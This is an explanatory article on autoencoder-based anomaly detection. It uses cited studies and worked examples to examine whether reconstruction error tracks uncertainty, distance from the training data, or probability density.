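# Does reconstruction error measure uncertainty, or only distance from the training data?

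## How reconstruction-based anomaly detection works

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The encoder turns the input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, into a short list of numbers called the code. The decoder turns the code back into something of the input's original size. Engineers use autoencoders to shrink data, clean up noisy images, and find anomalies such as fraudulent payments, failing bearings, or network intruders. A network trained on ordinary data should rebuild ordinary inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a bad reconstruction suggests that the input is unusual. Many users also treat the size of the mismatch between the input and its reconstruction as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the input.

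In the notation of Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, the rebuilt version of an input x is x̂ = decoder(encoder(x)). The mismatch between the two is the reconstruction error, and its usual form is the mean squared difference over the n features of the input:

error(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

If three sensors read 3, 5 and 4 and the network returns 3, 4 and 4, the error is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. Training repeatedly adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to reduce the average error over the training examples.

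The code usually has far fewer numbers than the input. If it were as wide as the input, the network could copy everything and would rebuild anomalies as well as anything else. A narrow code forces the network to exploit regularities in the training data. For example, if two sensors always rise and fall together, one number in the code can represent both. If the sensors later move apart, the decoder still returns them moving together, and the difference shows up as error.

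Practitioners mostly train such a network on normal examples only, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes. Labelled anomalies are scarce and expensive, and new faults may look nothing like earlier ones. In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) formally define the task as using normal samples to find a function that gives every new input an anomaly score, a number for how far it deviates from normality. Reconstruction error is one possible score. They call the setting semi-supervised because someone has to confirm that the training data are normal, and note that some papers call it unsupervised.

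The method assumes that the network rebuilds inputs unlike its training data less accurately than inputs like them. Training does not enforce this, because it only lowers the error on the training examples. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this puts no bound on what else the network can reproduce. The paper describes two opposite failures. The network may rebuild anomalies too accurately, or it may discard legitimate variation and rebuild some normal inputs badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that the error can be zero even for points very far from all the training data.

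Someone has to choose a threshold for how large the reconstruction error must be before an input is flagged as an anomaly. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets it at the 95th percentile of errors on normal training examples and flags any input above it. If new normal traffic behaves like the training traffic, this threshold will wrongly flag about 5% of normal inputs. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) flags the 5% of inputs with the largest errors, so it flags some inputs even when a batch contains no anomalies.

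With some labelled anomalies, one can tune the threshold directly. In *From Patterns to Threats*, Ogunsusi (2023) trained an autoencoder on about 1.1 million normal records of traffic between internet-connected devices, then chose the threshold with the best F1 score on separate validation data, of which 27% were attacks. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of attacks that raise an alarm.) On the test data, 96% of the alarms were real and the detector caught 73% of the attacks. But this method needs labelled attacks, which training only on normal data was meant to make unnecessary, and the best threshold for data with 27% attacks may not be the best when attacks are rare.

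### Ten autoencoders and 6,522 stellar spectra

A star's spectrum records its brightness at each wavelength, and the dips and bumps reflect the star's temperature and chemistry. Suzuki (2026), in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, used reconstruction error to look for unusual stars in the MaNGA Stellar Library, a large collection of spectra. Each spectrum has 4,563 brightness values. The encoder compresses them through layers of 2,048, 512, 128 and 32 units to a code of 10 numbers, and the decoder uses the same layer sizes in reverse.

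Suzuki trained ten networks of this design, each on a different random 2,000 of 2,770 spectra, and then ran all ten on a set of 6,522 spectra. Suzuki left rare types of star and faulty measurements in the training data, expecting them to be too few to affect what the networks learned to reproduce. Training minimised the error in the logarithm of brightness, but the anomaly score is the error in brightness itself, so the spectra are ranked by a slightly different quantity from the one the networks were trained to minimise.

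The median error was about 0.00016 and the 99th percentile about 0.001, with little variation between networks. The errors spread almost continuously over nearly their whole range, so there was no natural threshold, and Suzuki did not set one. For each network, Suzuki listed the five spectra with the largest errors, roughly 0.0018 to 0.0033, then looked for objects that appeared on more than one list. The paper discusses four of these objects.

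One is an ordinary cool red star with a bump in its spectrum near 9,500 ångströms, which three of the networks overshot. Suzuki knew of no stellar feature at that wavelength for this type of star. If activity on the star's surface had caused the bump, it should also have produced emission at certain hydrogen wavelengths, but there was none. The instrument's error estimate also rose at the same wavelength as the bump. Suzuki concluded that the instrument or the data processing had most likely caused it.

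Two more are carbon stars, whose carbon-rich atmospheres absorb light in broad molecular bands. One appears in all ten lists, but the other appears in only three, and several networks reconstructed it fairly well. Suzuki examined the network that reconstructed it best and found that the five training spectra with the nearest codes had weaker versions of similar bands. The network may have extrapolated from these milder cases. So the same star can have one of the largest errors under one network and a moderate error under another with the same design.

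The last is a red giant in a short, late phase of its life. It is just extremely red, without the peculiar bands of a carbon star, and fewer than ten stars in the data are in that colour range. Suzuki thinks the networks had to extrapolate to the far end of a continuous range.

Suzuki concludes from a large error that a spectrum deserves a look. The explanations came from star catalogues, the instrument's error estimates and comparisons of colour and brightness. This is a sensible use of the method, but the evidence for it is thin in places. At least two other objects appear in eight of the ten lists, more often than three of the four under discussion, and the paper doesn't explain them. Suzuki also had no labels for the 6,522 spectra, so there is no way to count the odd stars that the search missed because the networks rebuilt them well.

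### What a large error might mean

The stars had large reconstruction errors for quite different reasons, and the error alone was not enough to determine which reason applied to which star. Researchers interpret a large error in at least six ways.

- The input is far from every training example. A thermometer in a flat has only ever shown between 15 and 25 degrees, and today it shows 60.
- The input lies outside what the model can reproduce. The points that a decoder can produce form its output set, and like a kit for police sketches that contains no beards, it cannot draw a bearded man however many its makers have met.
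- The input is improbable, meaning that the data have low probability density there. Guests come to a restaurant around one and around seven, so somebody who arrives at four is unusual despite falling between two busy times.
- Noise or fine detail makes the input hard to compress. Anyone can redraw a clear sky from memory, but hardly anyone can redraw a patch of gravel, and gravel is perfectly ordinary.
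- The training data cover this kind of input poorly. A doctor who has treated two cases of a disease has little to go on with the third, and would do better after twenty more.
- The alarm is one to trust. A clear outline of a knife on an airport scanner justifies more confidence than a blur that only just looks suspicious.

These properties often occur together, which is partly why people confuse them. The 60-degree reading, for example, is far from the training data, improbable and poorly covered. But something can have some of these properties without the others, as with the gravel.

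Several of them involve uncertainty, a word with more than one technical sense. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard division. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, its parameters or the range of inputs where it holds, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For a prediction y at an input x, the two add up to the total variance:

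Var(y) = average over plausible models of [the variance of y under each model] + variance across plausible models of [the mean of y under each model]

The left-hand term of the sum is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even for somebody who knew the right model. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the plausible models come to agree. The boundary between them depends on the choice of model. A die roll, for example, counts as random unless one tracks the die's motion, which makes it predictable in principle. Haußmann and colleagues class out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, as a case of epistemic uncertainty because it is unclear whether the model still applies. They add that the method determines whether estimated uncertainty actually rises for such inputs.

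Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink with more data from the same source. Suppose every training record comes from machine A, whose output is a coin flip, but we want to predict the output of machine B, which depends entirely on a hidden switch. A million more records from A would not reduce our uncertainty about B, while a single record from B would eliminate it. Similarly, a detector trained only on normal examples may remain just as uncertain about anomalies after training on more normal examples.

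In anomaly detection, uncertainty may also concern the detector's classification of an input as normal or anomalous. Yong and Brintrup distinguish the anomaly score, which expresses how abnormal an input looks, from anomaly uncertainty, which expresses how likely the classification of that input is to be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.001. An input with an error of 0.00099 is classified as normal, but a slightly different network might have flagged it, so the classification is uncertain. An input with an error of 0.02 has a much higher score and, if the detector works well, its classification is much less likely to be wrong.

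### Ranking and calibration

A detector's score can be good because it ranks anomalies above normal inputs or, separately, because it gives an accurate probability that an input is anomalous.

The common measure of ranking is ROC-AUC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. It equals the share of all pairs of one anomaly and one normal input in which the anomaly scores higher, with each tie counted as half. A value of 1 means every anomaly outranks every normal input, which is Bouman and Heskes's definition of a perfect detector. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalies.

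Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines it for answers to questions, where about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% should be right. For a detector, about 80% of the inputs with a stated 80% chance of being anomalous should be anomalies.

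An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Three detectors score 100 inputs, of which 90 are normal and 10 are anomalies. The scores run from 0 to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for an anomaly, 0 for a normal input). A lower Brier score is better.

| Detector | Score of each normal input | Score of each anomaly | ROC-AUC | Anomalies implied by the scores | Brier score |
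|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 61 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.000 |

Detector A ranks the inputs perfectly, giving the anomaly the higher score in all 900 pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. But its scores are very poorly calibrated as probabilities. None of the 90 inputs given a 60% chance of being anomalous is an anomaly, and the scores add up to 61 expected anomalies when there are only 10. Detector B gives every input a 10% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding anomalies. Detector B still has the better Brier score.

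Detector C subtracts 0.6 from each of detector A's scores and multiplies the result by ten. This keeps the inputs in the same order, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the general result that a strictly increasing change of scale never alters ROC-AUC but can alter the Brier score. Choosing the two numbers for detector C required knowing which inputs were anomalies. All methods for turning reconstruction errors into probabilities similarly need either further data or an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

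Ogunsusi's detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.88, so a randomly chosen attack has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen normal record about 88% of the time. The ROC-AUC doesn't give the probability that a record with a particular error is an attack. Suzuki needed only a ranking, because a person then examined the highest-ranked results. An observatory that wanted to know how often a spectrum with an error of 0.002 is truly unusual would also need calibration.

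## Distance from the training data and distance from what the model can reproduce

Reconstruction error depends more directly on the set of outputs the decoder can produce than on the training data, and that set can extend far beyond the training examples. A large error does not necessarily mean that the input is far from everything in the training data.

Take the error here to be the ordinary distance ‖x − x̂‖ between an input and its reconstruction, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. It ranks inputs in the same order as the mean squared error. Since x̂ is itself a point in the output set, it cannot be closer to x than the nearest point of that set:

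‖x − x̂‖ ≥ distance from x to the output set

Yamaç and colleagues point out that the two sides are equal only when the network maps x to a nearest point of the set. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Suppose two sensors agree in all the training data, as in (0.3, 0.3), and the decoder turns a code t into (t, t). One encoder uses the average of the two readings as the code, and another uses the first reading. Both networks reconstruct all the training data perfectly. Given the input (3, 0), the network with the averaging encoder outputs (1.5, 1.5), which is the nearest possible output, and the error is 2.12. The other network outputs (3, 3), and the error is 3. So two networks with the same output set and the same training error can have different errors on a new input.

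The training examples limit how large the error can be. Suppose the network's output never moves more than L times as far as its input. By the triangle inequality, an input at distance r from a training example has an error of at most (1 + L) · r plus the error on that example. So if L is modest and the network reconstructs its training data well, a large error implies that the input is far from the training data. But an input far from the training data can still have a small error, because nothing forces the error to grow with distance.

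### The proof for linear models

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest model that compresses and rebuilds data. It finds the d directions along which the training data vary most and keeps only an input's coordinates along them. Assume that the data have mean zero, write an input as a row x of n numbers, and let the columns of the matrix V be the d directions. They have length one and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Then

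code = xV and x̂ = xVVᵀ

For PCA, the output set is the flat d-dimensional space spanned by the d principal directions it keeps. PCA reconstructs each input as the nearest point in that space, so the reconstruction error equals the input's distance from the output set.

Bouman and Heskes, building on a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp, prove that the error can be zero at any distance from the training data. Choose any code c and let a = cVᵀ. Rebuilding a gives

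aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so a has no error. By Pythagoras, its distance from a training example xᵢ satisfies

‖a − xᵢ‖² = ‖xᵢ − xᵢVVᵀ‖² + ‖c − xᵢV‖²

The first term of the sum is the squared error on the training example, and the second is the squared distance between the two codes. The codes of a finite training set lie in a bounded region, so we can choose c as far from all of them as we like, and a will be at least that far from every training example.

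The same proof covers linear autoencoders, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Several such layers are equivalent to one. At the best solution, the encoder's matrix is VC and the decoder's is C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C, so their product is VVᵀ, as in PCA. If the layers also add constants, the best constants subtract the mean of the training data before encoding and add it back afterwards. The set of possible outputs then passes through the mean but is still unbounded.

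For example, let the training points lie along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and let the code be one number. PCA finds the direction of the diagonal, and the code of an input is (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

| Input | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (10, 9) | 13.44 | (9.5, 9.5) | 0.5 | 12.0 |
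| (10, 10) | 14.14 | (10, 10) | 0 | 12.7 |

The point (10, 10) is about 18 times as far from the training data as (0.5, −0.5), but it has no reconstruction error. The points (0.5, −0.5) and (10, 9) have the same error at very different distances. This happens because the model has learned only that the two numbers should be equal. Similarly, two thermometers in a flat can agree perfectly at 60 degrees, even though that temperature is dangerously high. The code of (10, 10) is ten times as large as any code in training, so a check on distance in code space would catch this case.

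### Networks with ReLU and sigmoid units

Most modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave linearly far from their training data. They are usually built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Near the training data, different units switch on and off from place to place, so the network can bend its set of possible outputs to fit the data. Bouman and Heskes explain that this switching may stop beyond the edge of the data. The same few units then stay on however far one goes, and the network reduces to a linear map.

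A ReLU version of the diagonal example has the code max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2), and its decoder subtracts 2 and returns half the result for each coordinate. It reconstructs every training point perfectly, but it extrapolates in only one direction along the diagonal. The input (10, 10) has the code 22 and comes back as (10, 10), so its error is zero and doesn't flag it as unusual. The input (−10, −10) has the code 0 and comes back as (−1, −1), with a squared error of 162.

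Bouman and Heskes found a similar pattern when they trained small ReLU networks with one-number codes on two-dimensional data. After training on a single cloud of 100 points, the network rebuilt some points well outside the cloud almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the cloud occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error was still low in places. A network trained on two separate clouds had an area of low error between them.

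A sigmoid unit rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Far from the data, the output barely changes as the input moves further away, so the error grows. In the single-cloud experiment, the area of low error ended roughly where the data did. But with two clouds, the sigmoid network had a strip of low error running crosswise between them, where many points had smaller errors than real training points. Sigmoid units are also hard to train in deep networks, because the gradient used for training is almost zero at the flat ends.

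Bouman and Heskes then tested a larger network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers, and searched the possible codes on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, ran that image through the whole network, and recorded the error. The code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the training codes, produced an image that had some features of the training digits but didn't resemble any one of them. Its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. These errors must be sums over pixels, since the pixel values run from 0 to 1. A network trained on 0 and 1 gave a similar result. A mixture of the two digits, decoded from where their codes met, had an error of 0.022, while the smallest error on any training image was 1.61.

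These gaps come partly from how Bouman and Heskes made the images. A real digit has details that can't be stored in a two-number code, so even a typical 4 has a sizeable error, while an image from the decoder has no such details. The map also shows why the error can exceed the distance to the output set. Every image on the grid came from the decoder, so its distance to the output set was zero. Yet many of them had large errors, because the encoder didn't return them to the codes that produced them.

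*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for low reconstruction errors on inputs unlike the training data. Bouman and Heskes report that whether this happened depended on which digits they trained on and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In some runs, areas of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Some extrapolation is useful. For example, one area of low error at the edge of the 1s contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept as normal.

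The experiments therefore show that such failures exist and are easy to find on purpose, but they don't measure how often naturally occurring anomalies fall into these areas. Someone with only normal data can't measure that frequency either. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching a trained network for anomalies that it reconstructs well. For codes too large to search with a grid, they suggest an optimisation method that adjusts a candidate step by step to lower its reconstruction error.

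### Does a narrow code prevent the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether a network needs a narrow code to avoid copying its input, and about how much a narrow code helps.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, prove that a small enough code rules out the identity map, which returns every input unchanged. The two linear layers around the code reduce D numbers to d and expand them back to D. These layers can copy every input only if the product of their weight matrices is the identity. This requires D² equations to hold, but the matrices have only 2Dd adjustable weights, so Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible when d is below D/2. In fact, it is impossible for any d below D, because the product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D.

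But a detector can fail without copying every input. The diagonal example has the narrowest possible code, and the model still reconstructs (10, 10) without error. Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code for their digits to show that an identity map was not the cause of the failure.

Cai and colleagues accept that networks with small codes still reconstruct some lesions. In their theory, the ideal code contains all the information in a normal image and none that is specific to a lesion. They tried to get closer to this ideal by varying the code size on two chest X-ray datasets (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two brain scan datasets (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). The table gives the ROC-AUC for some of the sizes.

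| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shrinking the code to four numbers made detection much better on chest X-rays but worse on brain scans. With a one-number code, the Brain Tumor detector tended to score normal scans higher than scans with tumours. The best code size depends on the data, and finding it by comparing detection results requires labelled anomalies.

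Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, argue that autoencoders don't learn the identity map even without a narrow code. They removed this restriction either by making the code at least as wide as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code. They suggest that nonlinearity, the training algorithm and the penalty on large weights all keep the network from copying its input.

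In one test, everyday photographs from the CIFAR collection were normal and pictures of house numbers were anomalies. The best detector with a narrow code had an ROC-AUC of 0.696, and the best without one had 0.849. Both averaged the errors of ten networks. Almost all the gain came from skip connections, since widening the code alone gave only 0.699. In another test, with images of clothing as normal and handwritten digits as anomalies, skip connections lowered the ROC-AUC of a single ordinary autoencoder from 0.986 to 0.912. So removing the narrow code sometimes improves detection and sometimes worsens it.

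The number of entries in a code may also be the wrong measure of how narrow it is. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, observe that a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information in its decimal places, so they limit the information directly. Their network squeezes each entry of the code into the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise, so that the decoder can distinguish only a few levels. The noise limits how many bits can get through, however the encoder and decoder work. They apply this method to every path between the encoder and decoder, including the skip connections.

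This network has 32,768 code entries, which would be far too many by the usual rules. When trained on intact images, it had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.805 across seven sets of medical images at the best noise level. That level let through at most about 6,200 bits, compared with 131,072 in a raw image. With practically no noise, the mean fell to 0.590, and the ROC-AUC was below 0.5 on two of the sets. When Hanaoka and colleagues also corrupted the training images and had the network restore them, the noise made less difference, and the best mean was 0.828, compared with 0.797 without noise.

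The drop to 0.590 is hard to reconcile with a general claim that wide networks don't copy. Hanaoka and colleagues used a much deeper network than Yong and Brintrup and trained it on each image at least 250 times, rather than 20, which may explain the difference. It seems safest to conclude that a network with enough capacity can learn to copy, but whether it does depends on the architecture and the training. Limiting the information makes it impossible for the network to copy every input, but doesn't determine which inputs it uses that limited information to reproduce. The best noise level again varied between the sets of images.

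### Rebuilding from stored examples

A memory-augmented autoencoder restricts the codes that reach the decoder, rather than just their size. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, introduced the design. During training the network learns a fixed number of typical codes, the memory items m₁, …, m_N. For a new input, it compares the encoder's code with each item and replaces the code with a weighted average:

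new code = w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N

More similar items get larger weights. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the new code always lies between the memory items. In the diagonal example, suppose the memory items are the codes of (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network then cannot return anything beyond (1, 1), so (10, 10) has a squared error of at least 162 instead of zero.

The average could still fall between two groups of normal codes, and the network could then rebuild a mixture of them. To make this less likely, the network sets small weights to zero, leaving only a few items in each average. When Gong and colleagues trained it on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it returned a 5 of a similar shape, while a plain autoencoder rebuilt more of the 9.

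Memory raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.962 to 0.975 when one MNIST digit at a time was the normal class. On CIFAR photographs, it raised the average from 0.571 to 0.609, which is still poor. *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2020) develops a version in which most normal codes lie in the region between the memory items and anomalous codes lie outside it. When the encoder achieves this, restricting codes to that region changes anomalies much more than normal inputs.

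Later comparisons are less favourable. Cai and colleagues found that adding memory lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.826 to 0.639 on the BraTS2021 brain scans, with large differences between runs. On the RSNA chest X-rays, memory raised the ROC-AUC from 0.675 to 0.696, but a plain autoencoder with a four-number code reached 0.729. Bouman and Heskes object that memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at reconstruction in general. The worse reconstruction matters because a normal input unlike any combination of stored items will also have a large error.

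### Several kinds of normal data

Normal data often fall into several groups, such as different digits or the operating modes of a machine. Yamaç and colleagues use this to explain why networks rebuild mixtures of groups and sometimes rebuild normal data badly. They treat each group as lying, at least locally, in its own flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. The union of these subspaces contains only the points that belong to some group. Their span is the smallest flat space that contains all the groups, so it also contains every mixture of them.

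For example, a machine might have three sensors. In heating mode only the first reading varies, in pumping mode only the second varies, and all other readings stay at zero. The union consists of two lines, (t, 0, 0) and (0, t, 0). The span is the whole plane of readings (s, t, 0), including (3, 3, 0), which neither mode produces. This point is at distance 3 from the union but at distance 0 from the span. If the network's output set is the span and it maps each input to the nearest point in that set, the reconstruction error at (3, 3, 0) is zero. The error at (0, 0, 3) is still positive, because that point is at distance 3 from both the union and the span.

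A linear autoencoder cannot avoid this problem, because if it can produce (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), it can also produce their sum. A nonlinear network can in principle restrict its outputs to the union. This is the best possible target, because adding more points to the output set can only bring it closer to an anomaly or leave the distance unchanged. In a small test with two groups, Yamaç and colleagues found that a linear autoencoder with a two-number code had an ROC-AUC of 0.456, while a ReLU autoencoder with the same code size had 1.000. But ordinary training doesn't reward a network for leaving out the rest of the span.

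With too little capacity, the opposite happens, and the network discards what distinguishes the normal groups. Suppose there are ten equally common groups. All vary along one shared direction with variance 1, and each also varies along its own direction with variance 4. In the pooled data, each group's own direction has a variance of only 4/10, or 0.4, because the other nine groups don't vary along it. A linear autoencoder with room for one direction therefore keeps the shared one, and normal inputs have large errors along their groups' own directions. Yamaç and colleagues prove that linear autoencoders favor shared directions in this way when the groups have the same mean and their own directions are at right angles to each other, but for nonlinear networks this is only a prediction.

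To discourage a network from covering too much, they add a push-and-pull term to its training. Take a normal input x, add a disturbance to get x̃, and let x̂ be the network's reconstruction of x̃. If d is the distance between two points, the extra loss is

d(x̂, x) + max(0, α · d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

The left-hand part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The other part pushes it away from the disturbed input until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the disturbance. Training also minimises the usual reconstruction error on clean inputs.

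In the diagonal example, let x be (1, 1), x̃ be (10, 10) and α be 1. A network that returns (10, 10) has a loss of 12.7 from each part, or about 25.5 in total, while one that returns (1, 1) has zero loss. However, the disturbance has to move the point away from normal data. Moving (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) produces another normal point, so the extra loss would penalise the network for reconstructing it correctly.

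With α = 0, only the pull remains, and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore clean inputs from corrupted ones. Yamaç and colleagues also train a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using the same loss, to remove mixtures that the first fails to remove. They tested these changes on the digits 4, 5 and 7, treating all other digits as anomalies.

| Model | ROC-AUC |
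|---|---|
| Bouman and Heskes's design, two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, push-and-pull | 0.897 |
| The same with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| The same with a penalty that favours sparse codes | 0.928 |
| The same with parts of the training images masked | 0.929 |

Widening the code from two numbers to nine accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. The original code was too narrow, which fits the prediction about insufficient capacity. The increase from 0.893 to 0.897 is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The later gain from the second autoencoder is clearer, although adding it without push-and-pull changed nothing.

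Yamaç and colleagues then measured two errors for each image, one in the image itself and one in the code as it passed through the second autoencoder. They set the thresholds so that the two checks together would flag about 5% of normal images. The image error flagged 88% of the 8s, and the code error flagged 12%. For the 1s, the image error flagged 12% and the code error 58%. Their explanation is that an 8 lies outside the span of 4, 5 and 7, so the first autoencoder removes what is unusual about it. A 1 lies within the span but outside the union, so the first autoencoder preserves it, but the second often turns it into something like a 7.

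The results fit this account but don't establish it. A 1 also has very little ink, which could by itself keep its image error low. And the two checks together missed 87% of the anomalous 9s. The benefit of the second autoencoder depends heavily on which digits are normal. It raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.921 to 0.922 when the normal digits were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, but from 0.722 to 0.816 when every digit except 1, 3 and 7 was normal.

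The mathematical guarantee for push-and-pull follows directly from the loss and covers only the disturbances sampled in training. If the push part of the loss is at most ε for a disturbed input, the reconstruction error there is at least α times the size of the disturbance, minus ε. The loss gives no such bound for other inputs, so a network trained only on disturbances of size 1 around the diagonal could still reconstruct (10, 10) perfectly.

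In practice the effect can extend to disturbances that were not used in training. Yamaç and colleagues trained networks on clean photographs disturbed with blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression, then tested them on photographs with rain. The average ROC-AUC was 0.958 with push-and-pull and a second autoencoder, compared with 0.440 for a plain autoencoder.

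## Whether the error tracks probability density

Reconstruction error that doesn't grow with distance from the training data could still be useful if it were larger for rarer inputs. Probability density is the amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. In the restaurant example, density is low around four o'clock. If the error rose as density fell, sorting inputs by increasing error would order them from common to rare.

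The usual argument that it does starts from the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Centre a Gaussian on the reconstruction x̂ and give it the same fixed variance s² in every feature. The negative logarithm of its density at the input x is

−log p(x | x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖²/(2s²) + constant

so a smaller squared error means a higher density. But every input has its own Gaussian here, centred on its own reconstruction. The formula measures how well the code accounts for the input and leaves out how common that code is. A network that copied everything would give television static the same value as a family photograph. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, point out that the error is therefore not a likelihood, and that minimising it doesn't maximise the likelihood of the data.

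*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) states as background that the reconstruction error of certain autoencoders is "directly connected to the log-probability" of the data. It cites, among others, *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012), but the theorem in that paper links the error to the slope of the log-probability, not its value. *ZigZag*'s own experiments test an uncertainty measure inspired by reconstruction error. The network makes a prediction, takes it as an extra input and predicts again, and a large gap between the two predictions counts as high uncertainty. In tests on images, the gap correlated strongly with the network's actual prediction errors, but this doesn't bear on the claim about autoencoders.

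### What a denoising autoencoder learns

Alain and Bengio study denoising autoencoders whose inputs carry Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every feature, and whose training minimises the squared difference between the output and the clean input. They prove that the best possible reconstruction is

r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²)

Here r(x) is the network's output for the input x, and p(x) is the density of the clean data. The log-density gradient ∇log p(x) points in the direction in which log p rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The remainder o(σ²) shrinks faster than σ² as the noise gets weaker.

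The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. A noisy value x could have come from any clean value x − ε, where ε is the noise. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these clean values, weighted by how probable each one is. If the density rises to the right of x, more of the likely clean values are on the right, so the average shifts that way. For weak noise we can approximate the density p(x − ε) by p(x) − ε·p′(x). The noise averages zero and its square averages σ², so the weighted average is

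[x·p(x) + σ²·p′(x)] / p(x) = x + σ²·p′(x)/p(x)

and p′(x)/p(x) is the derivative of log p(x).

It follows that the size of the error is approximately

‖r(x) − x‖ ≈ σ² · ‖∇log p(x)‖

A small error means that the log-density is nearly flat around the input. This can happen at either a peak or a trough, so a small error doesn't imply high density.

For example, let half the data come from a Gaussian centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, both with variance 1. The log-density gradient is then −x + 3·tanh(3x), which gives these approximate values:

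| Point | Density | Log-density gradient | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.121 | −1 | σ² |
| 1 | 0.027 | 2 | 2σ² |
| 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −3 | 3σ² |

The point 4 is ordinary, with 27 times the density of the point 0, yet 0 has no error because the pulls from the two peaks cancel there. Any threshold low enough to flag 0 would flag everything else. In this example, only points within about 0.13 of zero have a smaller error than 4, so the blind spot is narrow. The harm depends on how many anomalies fall almost exactly halfway between two kinds of normal data.

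Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in a trained network. They generated 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, trained a denoising autoencoder on them, and drew an arrow from each location to its reconstruction. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest arm. Halfway between two arms, they switched direction, and the error there was close to zero although there were no data. They conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to treat the error of such networks as an energy, a quantity that is low exactly where density is high. They trained the network several times and show the two best-looking results, so the figures illustrate the theorem but don't indicate how reliably trained networks match it.

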